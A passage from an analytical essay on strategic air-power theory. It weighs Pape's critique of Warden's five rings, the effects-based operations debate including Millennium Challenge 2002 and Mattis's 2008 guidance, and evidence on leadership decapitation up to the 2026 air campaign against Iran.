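| Civilians | 4 of 12 | 8 of 24 |

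Attackers succeeded a third of the time whether or not civilians were highly vulnerable. Without nuclear weapons, they succeeded only when the target's military strategy was in serious trouble.

The figures depend on Pape's own ratings. He defined military vulnerability as the leaders' expectations of being able to take or hold the territory, and leaders who expect to lose a territory anyway have a reason to concede it. Some of the correlation is therefore built into the definition. A scholar who knows that a government gave in may also be more likely to conclude that it had lost hope. Pape calculated that the result would remain statistically significant after ten more wrong predictions, which protects it against scattered mistakes but not against a consistent bias.

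Some of the outcomes are also debatable. Pape counted the German attack on Poland in 1939 as successful coercion, although Germany and the Soviet Union conquered the country and its government went into exile without surrendering. Yet he counted the defeat of Germany in 1945 as a failure because the Allies had to conquer it. Classifying each case as only a success or a failure leaves out how much the target gave up. The coercion of North Vietnam in 1972 counts as a success, although North Vietnam kept its troops in the South.

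Other critics objected to the whole approach. According to War on the Rocks, many found the four categories too mechanistic, and Barry Watts thought Pape's view of war was too linear and left too little room for chance and friction. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, treats military coercion as a form of limited war. Pape admitted that coercion by denial can be hard to tell from ordinary fighting. If the enemy loses hope only after most of its army is defeated, coercion spares the attacker little fighting.

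Pape's survey hardly tests Warden's theory, which is its most important limitation as evidence against Warden. Pape rated civilian and military vulnerability, not damage to leadership, and he regarded the 1991 war with Iraq as the first real test of decapitation. The survey's 40 cases are good evidence that denial works better than punishment, but Warden had also rejected direct attacks on civilians.

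### Warden's reply

Warden answered Pape in *Security Studies* in 1997. According to War on the Rocks, he complained that Pape had given decapitation too little credit and had focused too much on defeating the enemy's armed forces. He also pointed out that states fight over many things besides territory.

Pape responded in the same issue with "The Air Force Strikes Back", an article addressed to both Warden and Watts. In his book, he had already answered the first two complaints. He had discussed decapitation at length and devoted a chapter to Iraq, where Saddam Hussein survived the bombing of his command system. He had also denied that destroying military targets is enough. Germany lost its surface navy in the Second World War with little effect on the outcome, because its strategy did not depend on moving resources overseas. Pape wanted attackers to defeat the enemy's plan, which may mean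 leaving much of its army alone.

Warden's point about territory is stronger. Pape assumed that serious disputes are mainly about land, and it is harder to say what denial means when the demand is to stop supporting terrorists or to give up a weapons program. For example, in the Small Wars Journal summary, Schmitt argues that Iran can keep ships out of the Strait of Hormuz by maintaining a credible threat to them. This takes little military capacity, so the strategy is hard to defeat by bombing. Pape's question about how the enemy expects to succeed is still the right one, but in this case the attacker has few targets to bomb.

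In *Warden Vs Pape*, Bence (2000), an Air Force major, tried to combine the two theories. He noted that Pape himself admitted that denial wins only the territory denied, that the pressure has to continue until there is a settlement, and that the method is expensive. Bence recommended attacking leaders and armed forces at the same time, as the coalition did in 1991 and NATO did against the Bosnian Serbs in 1995. The advice is sensible, but these wars can't show that both kinds of attack were necessary, since the attackers used them together. In Bosnia, Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also taking ground from the Serbs, which is the kind of pressure Pape thought decisive.

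### Coercing and disabling

Pape's formula describes a choice, so it applies to coercion but not to paralysis, which is meant to leave the enemy unable to resist, regardless of what its leaders decide. Warden wanted both, and Pape's evidence applies very differently to each.

Pape defines coercion so that the target government still has forces capable of organized resistance. If Warden's attack worked perfectly and the attacker then imposed its terms on a helpless country, Pape would call that brute force and count it as a failure of coercion. If the attack changed the situation before the enemy could respond at all, he would call it a fait accompli and leave it out of his survey. The survey therefore cannot refute the claim that a state can be paralyzed, though it also contains no example of a paralyzed state.

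Pape also argued that paralysis was "virtually impossible" to achieve at the national level. National leaders mostly make broad decisions, such as where to attack, and armies take days or weeks to carry them out, so a short delay in the order rarely matters. An order can be short enough for a courier to deliver if the telephones fail. Field commanders often have authority to act in an emergency without asking. In 1941, when Stalin could not follow the battle for Moscow from the rear, he sent Georgi Zhukov to the front with the power to give orders on the spot.

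Pape did accept that an attacker can paralyze an army in the field. In Normandy in 1944, Allied aircraft bombed headquarters, railways and supply depots, and Field Marshal Rommel reported that his troops could hardly move. Pape compared commanding an army in the field to running a railroad, where heavy loads travel on a few lines to a tight schedule and one break causes jams everywhere. Directing a war from the capital is more like a car trip, where a driver who finds one road closed can take another. The comparison is convincing for a slow war between large armies, but less so when everything depends on a few hours, as when Deptula wanted Iraq's air defense centers out of action while aircraft flew past them.

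The authority of field commanders is also a problem for coercion. If Ardia's corps fights on without orders, an isolated president may be unable to call it off. Japan surrendered in August 1945 with two million soldiers still in the home islands, and Pape considered this the most successful case of modern coercion. The surrender depended on a government that could still make a decision and an army that received the order and obeyed it. If an attacker had completely isolated Tokyo, it might have had to fight those soldiers.

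The attacker's aim determines which of the two Warden needs. If the aim is to stop Ardia from launching an offensive next week, disabling its command may be enough, and nobody in Ardia has to agree to stop. If the aim is to make Ardia withdraw from the province, someone in Ardia must order the withdrawal and be obeyed. Warden usually had this second kind of aim in mind, since he wanted every attack to influence the enemy's leaders, and Pape's objection applies to it in full. The attackers could avoid the objection by paralyzing the corps and retaking the province themselves, but they would need ground troops.

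## The complexity objection: effects on a society cannot be planned

Pape and Warden disagreed about what makes a government give in, but both expected an attacker to know roughly what bombing would lead to. A third group of critics doubts this. They regard a society as a complex adaptive system, whose parts react to one another and to the attack. An engineer can predict with some confidence that destroying Ardia's three transformers will black out the capital, but these critics hold that nobody can predict what the ministries, the clan elders and the president will do next, so a plan that depends on their behavior is a guess.

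The critics made this case mainly in a dispute over effects-based operations, a planning method that grew out of Warden's ideas in the 1990s. Planners using it start with the change they want in the enemy's behavior and work back to the actions that should cause it.

### From five rings to effects-based operations

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), Warden's group in the Pentagon often discussed such an approach, and David Deptula put a column labeled "effects" in his first attack plan for the war with Iraq. The column added the purpose of the destruction to the usual list of what to destroy.

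Kreighbaum (2004) set out the reasoning in more detail in *Force-Application Planning*. Kreighbaum, an Air Force navigator who had flown in the Gulf War, wanted planners to start from the objective, ask what effects would achieve it, and only then look for targets. He thought they usually chose targets first and accepted whatever followed from destroying them.

A first-order effect is the damage itself. A second-order effect is what the damage does to the system around it, and third-order and later effects follow from that. In the first two days of the 1991 war, coalition aircraft hit 11 Iraqi power plants and seven transformer and switching stations. The physical damage was modest, but Iraq lost 60 percent of its power capacity. Kreighbaum valued attacks like these, in which one bomb disables much more than it hits. He also saw that a plan could fail either because the damage didn't produce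 the second-order effect or because that effect occurred but didn't advance the objective.

### A database of nodes and links

Around 2000, US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed new methods for all the American services, took up the idea and added two techniques. In system-of-systems analysis, analysts divided an adversary into political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. They drew important people, places and things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. Operational net assessment combined this work in a database meant to help a commander see which actions against which nodes would produce the effect he wanted. Zweibelson (2023), in *Beyond the Pale*, describes the result as an attempt to reduce warfare to diagrams that a military with enough technology could map and manipulate.

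The database improved on the five rings in one respect, by letting analysts record connections that the rings tended to obscure, such as Ardia's port and banks depending on the same substation. But the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of nodes. The complete three-level analysis of Ardia had 155 boxes, which can form 11,935 pairs. Even if analysts fill in every link correctly, they still don't learn what the port's manager will do when the power fails.

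### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose the attackers expect the blackout to end the war in five steps. The table gives two sets of invented odds that each step will happen if the previous one has.

| Order | Expected effect | Equal odds | Uneven odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bombs destroy the transformers | 80% | 95% |
| Second | The capital stays dark for months | 80% | 95% |
| Third | The port and banks close, and the clan elders lose money | 80% | 80% |
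| Fourth | The elders turn against the war | 80% | 60% |
| Fifth | The president orders the army home | 80% | 40% |
| | **The whole chain holds** | **33%** | **17%** |

Planners who are right about each link 80 percent of the time will probably feel that they understand Ardia well. Yet the whole chain holds only about a third of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

To have an 80 percent chance of success over five links, planners would have to be right about each link roughly 96 percent of the time.

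The uneven odds are more realistic, since planners know more about bombs and transformers than about clan politics. With these odds, greater accuracy adds little. Even if the bombs were certain to destroy the transformers, the chance of success would rise only from 17 to 18 percent, whereas raising the odds of the president's decision from 40 to 60 percent would lift it to 26 percent. Warden's claim that precision had made war certain applies only to the first link, the destruction of the transformers.

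Parallel attack offers a partial answer, because the attackers can start several chains at once. With three separate chains, each with a 33 percent chance, at least one succeeds about 70 percent of the time. In practice the chains share links. If all three end with the same decision by the president, and the chance of that decision is 80 percent, the combined chance falls to 64 percent. Adding more targets can never raise the combined chance above the chance of the decision itself, whether that is 80 percent or 40 percent.

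A short chain of effects is much more likely to work than a long one. Deptula's attack on Iraq's air defense centers had only two links, so by this arithmetic it had a much better chance of success than a plan to change a government's policy by attacking its electricity supply, which has more links.

### Why a society is worse than a chain

The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same during the attack. In a society, the odds change, partly because of the attack, and later links in the chain can affect earlier ones.

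Such feedback can help either side. A blackout in Ardia might stop the pumps that supply fuel to backup generators. The telephones would then fail, repair crews could not coordinate, and the blackout would last longer. Or the blackout might anger people so much that thousands volunteer to help the crews and the elders no longer dare to criticize the president. Planners could reasonably predict either outcome, and if they predict the wrong one, they will be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

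Ardians can also find substitutes. The port might bring in ships with generators, and the banks might go back to paper.

Thresholds make it risky to extrapolate from early results. If each of the three transformers can carry 50 units of power and the capital uses 90, losing one has no visible effect, because the other two can carry 100. If a second is lost, the last one overloads and shuts down, and the capital loses all its power. An analyst who judged by the first strike would wrongly conclude that attacking transformers was useless. Engineers can calculate this threshold in advance, but nobody can calculate how many weeks without power it would take for the elders to abandon the president.

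The greatest difficulty is that an enemy, unlike a storm, can deliberately change its behavior in response to a forecast. If Ardia's president guesses that the attackers are counting on the elders, he can compensate the elders for their losses or arrest their sons. How Ardians behaved in the last crisis is then a poor guide to how they will behave in the next one. More powerful models might help with feedback and thresholds, but they are less likely to help with an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable.

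Some effects may still be predictable despite these points. Kreighbaum relied on the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1997 book *System Effects* describes how actions in a closely connected system can have delayed, disproportionate and unintended results. Jervis added that straightforward effects are also common, since no stable society could exist without them. Disproportionate results can also favor the attacker, as they did with the Iraqi grid. Kreighbaum concluded that planners should state their expectations as probabilities and hedge by combining attacks that simply destroy enemy forces with riskier ones meant to disable whole systems.

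Jobbágy (2009), in *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, was more pessimistic. Drawing on Clausewitz, he argued that several causes normally act together in war, so nobody can trace an effect to one of them unless the two are closely linked. The further an effect is from its cause, the more other factors a planner has to consider. This makes Warden's successes in 1991 hard to interpret. Iraqi soldiers abandoned their tanks after weeks of bombing of every kind, when they were also hungry, afraid and facing a ground attack, and no planner could say how much each factor had contributed.

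### Millennium Challenge 2002

U.S. Joint Forces Command tested its new methods in the summer of 2002. Its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. An American force, called Blue, used effects-based operations and operational net assessment against a regional enemy, called Red, in a scenario set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had criticized such ideas since the 1990s, commanded Red.

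Van Riper gave his version in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. After Blue sent an ultimatum, Red struck first, attacking Blue's fleet with aircraft, ships and missiles together. A retired naval officer judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, because Blue needed the rest to continue the exercise.

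Red's commander also avoided communications that Blue could intercept. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields signaled to aircraft with lights. Blue's database described these habits, but Blue still expected Red to switch to cell phones and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed certain nodes. The database also contained a warning of the attack on the fleet, a report that Red was practicing simultaneous strikes against an important American ship.

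Some of Blue's actions had unwanted effects. On the night of July 30, it planned to fly transport aircraft along a route that it thought antiaircraft missiles threatened, although earlier attacks had already destroyed the missiles. In Van Riper's account, Blue's response to the supposed threat cut civilians off from medical care, and some of them died. A plausible Red propaganda campaign then contributed to a third-order effect, in which Blue redirected its surveillance at a critical time.

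From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to Red's forces directly. The controllers increasingly scripted the fighting so that live events, such as a parachute landing, could go ahead on schedule. Blue's commander praised one planned raid as a success for operational net assessment, but the information for it had come from special operations staff among the controllers. They later worked backward to connect the raid to the database.

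Van Riper was not a neutral witness, and the scripting spoiled the exercise as a test for both sides. A contest involving two staffs and a computer also cannot show how a real society behaves under attack. The exercise's most useful evidence concerns the database. Blue had the right information about Red's couriers and the coming strike, but it made little difference. Collecting more nodes and links would not have solved that problem. Red's opening attack was close to what Warden recommended, and it worked because it depended on sinking ships rather than changing anyone's mind.

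### The Mattis guidance

General James Mattis, another Marine, took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. On August 14, 2008 he ordered it to stop using, sponsoring or exporting effects-based operations, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis, in both name and substance. Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, endorsed nine criticisms from the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers:

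- The method assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve.
- It cannot correctly anticipate how leaders, societies and other complex systems will react.
- It requires more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can obtain.
- It is too prescriptive and overengineered.
- It neglects human passion, imagination and willpower.
- It centralizes decisions and encourages headquarters to micromanage.
- Staffs run it, when commanders should.
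- It fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction.
- Its vocabulary is confusing.

Mattis began his argument with the enemy, who is smart, adapts and has free will. He wrote that war involves an infinite number of variables, so no scientific method can accurately predict the outcome of an action, and that no amount of technology or training would change this. He also warned against assuming that what works in one theater will work in another. In his view, the hope of predicting effects made American headquarters demand ever more information, when they should have been learning to act without it.

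Mattis's main example was Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. Studies of the war found that some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could completely immobilize an enemy, with little need for ground troops. Israeli commanders also wrote orders in a new vocabulary that thousands of their officers could not understand. Mattis acknowledged that Israel's forces performed poorly for several reasons, but he considered their reliance on effects-based ideas one of the most important.

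He kept parts of the method. He thought it worked for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, roads and railways, where an attacker can measure the results. He also kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets, the study of an enemy's history, culture and politics, and regular checks on whether an operation was making progress. American doctrine could go on using "effects" to mean desired outcomes. He left NATO's version alone because the alliance used the term mainly for coordinating military and civilian work. He wanted to replace the rest with mission-type orders, which tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them choose how.

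Mattis's distinction between closed and adaptive systems is the most valuable part of the guidance, because it separates the links in the Ardian chain that planners can calculate from those they can't. They can calculate the first two, from the bombs to the blackout, though even a power grid has engineers who improvise. The last two depend on what the elders and the president decide. By Mattis's own standards, then, an attacker can plan the attack if he only needs the capital to be dark, but not if he needs the president to withdraw.

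Other parts of the guidance are weaker. Several of the nine criticisms concern bad procedure, which a better staff could correct without giving up the idea. Mattis also pointed to the inconclusive results of precision bombing in Iraq and Kosovo, but those results are evidence against relying on air power alone, and a planner can think about effects while using ground troops. His argument from infinite variables would also rule out ordinary military planning, since a commander who orders a battalion to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross is also predicting the effect of an action.

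### The defenders' reply

Deptula answered that Mattis had condemned something the Air Force never proposed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the staff of Joint Forces Command had, over his objections, turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps. Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, wrote that the command had made a valuable idea unusable by promising impossible predictability and tying the idea to deterministic software. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) also argued that the original idea had never required perfect intelligence.

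Their opponents conceded much of this. Van Riper agreed that Warden and Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems, and he blamed the command's version for most of the damage. In a 2021 letter quoted by Zweibelson, Mattis wrote that he had always agreed with the Air Force's use of the method for targeting. He thought the "fatal flaw" was the command's misapplication of it.

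The method also had supporters outside the Air Force's leadership. In *Live on, EBO* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), an officer defended both effects-based planning and system-of-systems analysis. The officer had received training from the command at Pacific Command in 2003 and later managed effects with the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq. Some airmen suspected that Mattis wanted to protect the ground forces' budgets and influence. They may have been right, but his motives have no bearing on how predictable societies are.

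Deptula's strongest point is that every commander has to think about effects, because the alternative is to destroy things without asking why. Mattis did not want that either. He insisted on stating the purpose of every order, so the two sides differed less on this point than they seemed to.

But Deptula's reply also makes the idea harder to test. If effects-based operations are simply clear thinking about ends, successful campaigns will tend to look like examples of them and failed ones will not. Deptula credited effects-based operations with the victory of 1991 and the quick overthrow of the Taliban in Afghanistan, and he blamed the long war that followed on the decision to abandon them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, airmen made a similar claim about the troubles after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

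The modest version also supports Warden less than its defenders suggest. His theory requires that an attack on vital points paralyze a state or change its leaders' minds, and a habit of asking about effects does not tell a planner whether an attack will do either. The database was meant to supply that knowledge. Defenders who give it up as unworkable must rely on the planner's judgment about the last steps between the attack and its intended effect.

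### What survived

The Air Force kept the idea, and its current doctrine on strategic attack is very close to Warden's thinking. Under *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack* (August 2025), planners are to reason from objective to effect to target, and then to the means of attack. They should look for small blows that cause changes throughout the enemy's system, and strike many targets at once to increase the chance of "paralysis or collapse".

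He might be less comfortable with the cautions. The Air Force now accepts that enemy systems adapt and do not always follow clear rules of cause and effect, and that indirect effects are often unpredictable. It cites the bombing of Germany's ball-bearing factories as a case where analysts wrongly assumed a passive enemy. It also cautions that damage may build up unseen until a system suddenly fails, and so advises patience. That is good advice if the threshold exists and the attacker is close to it, but otherwise it would prolong a failing campaign.

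The Air Force has not fully reconciled these cautions with its instructions. It wants a clear causal connection between each attack and a strategic objective. It cites the American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen as a recent success. It says the strikes and a deployment of B-2 bombers made Iran fear an attack on itself, so Iran reduced its support for the Houthis. This explanation has several steps and depends on the private calculations of Iran's leaders, but the Air Force offers no evidence of those calculations.

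Zweibelson argues that the same reasoning survived well beyond the Air Force under other names. NATO's planning directive still requires staffs to create effects that achieve their objectives and lead to a single end state chosen in advance. He finds similar assumptions in center of gravity analysis and in CARVER, a system in which planners score each possible target on qualities such as importance and vulnerability, then compare the totals. Zweibelson thinks this scoring is useful for bombing a bridge but misleading for a social network. In his view, such tools treat an enemy as a body with one brain, whose parts make no choices of their own. He believes Mattis could ban the terms more easily than the way of thinking, because armed forces tend to trust ideas simple enough for everyone to understand.

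He gives good evidence that the vocabulary and the tools persisted. It is less clear that they all reflect the same mistake, since anyone who acts for a purpose starts from a goal and works back to the means. The mistake is to keep following the first chain of reasoning after events have shown it to be wrong. To avoid this, Zweibelson wants planners to prepare for several possible futures, and Jobbágy wants them to put learning and adaptation ahead of planning for particular effects.

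An attacker who takes this advice will strike, see how the enemy responds and then decide what to strike next. That conflicts with parallel attack, in which most of the strikes land before anyone has learned anything from the first. Warden had a good reason to avoid pauses, because the enemy learns during them too. Which approach is better depends on which side would learn more from a pause, and planners are unlikely to know that before the war starts.

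## Does a state stop functioning when its leaders are killed?

Warden put leadership at the center of his diagram because he thought leaders direct everything around them, so removing them could stop a state from acting as a unit. Before 2026, most of the evidence on this question came from terrorist and insurgent groups, and from rulers who had died in office, usually one at a time. That year, the United States and Israel killed about forty senior Iranian officials in less than a minute.

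### Armed groups that lose their leaders

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, collected 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which someone killed or captured a leader of a terrorist organization. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), she counted a case as a success if the organization was then inactive for two years. Losing a leader did not make groups collapse more often than they would have anyway. Large, old and religious groups were especially likely to survive.

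Bryan Price reached a more favorable result in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), which followed 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008. He estimated that a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect halved by the time a group was ten years old, and after about twenty years it may have disappeared.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jordan asked whether a group collapsed soon after the attack on its leader, while Price counted the group's end whenever it came. A group that loses its leader can end years earlier than it otherwise would and still carry out bombings in the following months. Jordan's measure is closer to Warden's aim, which was paralysis within days.

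Both studies face the problem that governments don't choose their targets at random. The leaders of a failing group may be easier to catch, which would make targeting leaders look more effective than it is. Governments may also hunt hardest for the leaders of the strongest groups, which would make it look less effective. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts, using 118 attempts from 90 campaigns against insurgents. Governments that removed the leader were more likely to win, and their wars tended to end sooner. This comparison is better because luck partly decides whether an attempt succeeds, but good intelligence also plays a part, and it would help a government win in other ways too.

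Even if Johnston is right, armed groups are a weak guide to states. Price thought terrorist leaders were hard to replace because their groups are violent, secret and held together by shared beliefs. A state can fill a vacant post with an ordinary official, and the ministry will go on paying salaries and issuing orders. Members of an armed group that breaks up can go home or join another group, but a country's police officers and power engineers still live there and need their wages. Price's results also suggest that an attacker would have little chance of success against a state as old as Iran's Islamic Republic, which dates from 1979.

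### Rulers who die in office

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Unlike a missile strike, however, old age and illness often give a regime time to prepare.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken identified 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 of which killed the leader. Like Johnston, they compared successful attempts with failed ones. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one, while killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Their earlier paper, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), covers 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, especially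 those who had ruled without parties or legislatures.

These studies suggest that a ruler's death can change what a state does, particularly where power is personal, but that the state usually keeps functioning. They provide little evidence about an attack that also kills the ruler's likely successors and damages the communications those successors would need.

### The attack on Iran

The most detailed account of the first weeks of the war is *La fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri. According to the study, Israel proposed a campaign to kill Iran's leaders, destroy its means of retaliation, provoke a popular uprising and replace the regime. Several senior American officials doubted the last two aims, but on February 26 President Trump approved the attack. Israeli intelligence about a high-level meeting in Tehran hastened his decision.

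The attackers had unusual advantages. Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had already weakened Iran's air defenses, and Israeli spies had penetrated its security services. In January, Iranian forces had crushed mass protests, killing 3,000 people by the government's own count and possibly tens of thousands.

On February 28, the attackers hit three meetings in Tehran at the same time and killed about forty important officials in forty seconds. Thirty missiles struck one compound, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The dead also included the defense minister, an intelligence chief and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime alongside the regular army. Noël and Tenenbaum know of no other decapitation on this scale in military history.

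About 200 Israeli and 100 American aircraft made nearly 900 attacks in the first twelve hours. Besides the leaders, they struck air defenses, missile launchers and naval bases. The American military reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure Michael Schmitt cites in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. Trump told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished. On March 4, Israel also bombed the headquarters of the Guards, their foreign operations branch and the Basij, a militia that helps the regime control the population.

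The government survived 40 days of bombing. The campaign involved almost 19,000 sorties and about 24,000 strikes, according to Noël and Tenenbaum, but no major ground operation or effective armed uprising. They consider it the first attempt since 1945 to overthrow a major regional government from the air alone.

### How Iran kept fighting

Iran began retaliating on the first day with a salvo of missiles and drones that lasted two to three days. Daily ballistic missile launches then fell by 86 percent. After about a week, Iran had reorganized and was firing at a lower but steady rate. Nobody can tell how much of the drop was the paralysis Warden predicted from the loss of commanders, because Iran had also lost launchers and used up much of its missile stock.

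Iranian officers had spent two decades preparing for an attack of this kind. They had watched the United States defeat Saddam Hussein's government in 26 days in 2003, and in 2005 Khamenei ordered a study of how to survive American decapitation strikes. Iran called the result mosaic defense. From 2008, the Guards divided into 31 provincial corps, each with its own intelligence, supplies and Basij battalions. Provincial commanders received orders in advance, and sensitive posts had planned successors three to seven levels deep.

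A calculation shows why planned successors matter. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of killing each official in Ardia, the invented country, on the first night.

| Named successors | People the attacker must kill | Chance that all of them die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% |
| Three | 4 | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |
| Seven | 8 | 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% |

The calculation assumes that the successors are in different places and equally capable. If they all attend one meeting, a single missile may kill them, which is why the meetings in Tehran were such valuable targets. The seventh choice for a post may also be much worse at the job than the first, though he can still pass on orders.

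Mosaic defense weakened the government's control over its forces. From March 1, Iranian drones struck two Omani ports and tankers off Muscat, killing about fifteen people, although Oman had not joined the war. On March 2, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that the government had not chosen these strikes and that military units had acted independently on earlier general instructions. The attacks continued. Tehran also disavowed attacks on Turkey and Cyprus.

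If Araghchi was telling the truth, the attackers had partly achieved what Warden wanted, because the central government had lost control of some of its forces. But Warden expected such forces to become ineffective, and these kept attacking, even hitting a country their government did not want to fight. Warden could still argue that this showed disorder at the top. Even so, the loss of control did not make Iran any less dangerous to Oman and the ships offshore.

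Iran's most effective response needed little central direction. From March 1, its forces attacked ships around the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. About thirty incidents were enough to raise the cost of war insurance from roughly 0.25 percent of a ship's value to 3 percent, and many owners stopped sending ships through. Reopening the strait then became a new objective for the countries attacking Iran.

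### A new leader and a longer war

Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was reportedly injured in the attack that killed his father, succeeded him in March. By late October he had not appeared in public and had communicated only through written messages, according to Naharnet's *Iran says supreme leader met with security chief over Hormuz* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know how much he governs. If he governs very little, that is further evidence that Iran does not depend on one person.

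The two sides agreed to a cease-fire on April 8, but Iran partly closed the strait again the next day. On April 13, the US Navy began to blockade Iranian shipping. In June, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum with Trump to end the war (RFE/RL, *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*). Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would let it sell oil freely while negotiators spent 60 days on a final agreement (ABC7 Los Angeles, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026).

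The memorandum was dated June 17. On June 20 Iran declared the strait closed again, citing Israel's continuing attacks in Lebanon, according to The Business Times' *Iran says the Strait of Hormuz is closed again* (2026). Because Tehran announced and explained the closure itself, it looks more like policy than a sign that the government had lost too much control to keep a promise.

The cease-fire broke down in July. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reports that Trump declared it over while talks continued, and Al-Monitor's *Iran supreme leader vows revenge for father's killing* (2026) reports the new supreme leader's vow. The American blockade, paused since June 18, resumed on July 13. In early August Trump canceled another round of large strikes and said talks were under way. Iran denied that they were, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over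 talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026). By late September the two governments were discussing a phased deal to reopen the strait and lift the blockade, according to Arab News' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

That fall, Gulf producers moved enough oil around the strait to bring exports close to their prewar level (Khatib, *Tanker attacks spread inside Gulf as Hormuz traffic hits 2-month low*, 2026). Small tankers also crossed with their tracking systems off and transferred their cargoes to larger ships on the other side. Iran responded by attacking more often. A British maritime monitoring center recorded 31 attacks in and around the strait in October, compared with 53 from March through September (ABC News, *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level*, 2026).

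The blockade has hurt Iran badly. By November the country had no oil at sea, according to shipping data in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian attacks in Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman highest*. At the end of the month it had power cuts, and the dollar reached a record 3 million rials, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026).

The state still works, however. In November the Guards unveiled what they called a new underground missile site, and the head of the armed forces toured it, according to Iran International's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards unveil new underground missile site* (2026). On December 1 an official of the Guards' navy said Iran would soon act against the blockade and might attack American military and civilian interests, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter US blockade* (2026). On December 5 the foreign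 minister defended the January killings and said the government would do the same again if necessary, according to Iran International's *Iran FM defends January crackdown, vows to repeat it if necessary* (2026).

### Whether this was Warden's plan

In mid-March, less than three weeks into the war, Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Strategic Paralysis and Escalatory Spillover* called the campaign a textbook example of Warden's method. It assigned attacks on leaders to the first ring, energy and missile production to the second, and ports and communications to the third. According to the paper, the campaign also put psychological pressure on the population, and attacks on ships and aircraft mainly protected the attackers while they dismantled the inner rings.

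The fit is real but not very informative, because almost any large air campaign would put something in every ring, and the Iranian navy appears under both infrastructure and fielded forces. The analysis was better on what might go wrong. It warned that Iran could hand authority to regional commanders and that killing leaders might start a struggle over the succession. Iran had already prepared to hand over authority in this way, but no open struggle followed.

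Noël and Tenenbaum doubt that Warden's theory explains the plan. They point out that he did not recommend systematically killing leaders and was more interested in the points that keep a system working. They trace the campaign to Israeli practice instead, including a preference for striking first and a long history of assassinating enemies. After its disappointing war with Hezbollah in 2006, the Israeli air force had also spent years learning to find and attack targets faster.

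Israel's most recent model for attacking an enemy's leadership was its own campaign against Hezbollah. In September 2024, Israel blew up the pagers and radios of many of the group's members and then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. It killed his successor in early October. Hezbollah was briefly so weak that Lebanon's parliament could elect a president after more than two years without one. Officers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards then arrived and rebuilt Hezbollah's military wing, which suggested that the effect of such attacks might not last.

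If the Ifri study is right, the war was an imperfect test of Warden's model. His defenders could say that the attackers concentrated on killing officials instead of cutting the connections that allowed others to replace them. This argument is limited because the attackers also hit command centers and communications networks, and because Warden expected success against the leadership ring to affect the whole system. Few attackers will reach that ring as successfully as these did. The war is strong evidence that killing leaders is not enough to paralyze a prepared state, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an attacker disabled all five rings.

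### Reversing the rings

Jacob Stoil, a historian at the US Army War College, thinks the rings are useful but that their order depends on the regime. In War Room's *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran*, also from March 2026, he distinguishes fragile states from robust ones. In a fragile state, the security forces have little loyalty to the regime, subordinates cannot act on their own and nobody has organized the succession. A state may also be fragile because it depends on a charismatic leader whom nobody can replace. Killing the leaders of a fragile state might have the effect Warden expected.

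Stoil considers Iran robust, although many Iranians want the regime gone. Its security forces are present in every city and rural district, and many of their members are loyal to the system as well as to whoever leads it. Iranians who have watched these forces put down protests for a decade have good reason to stay home until something changes locally. Stoil therefore advised the United States and Israel to work from the outside inward, attacking local units of the Guards, the Basij and the police until those units could no longer suppress a revolt or no longer wanted to.

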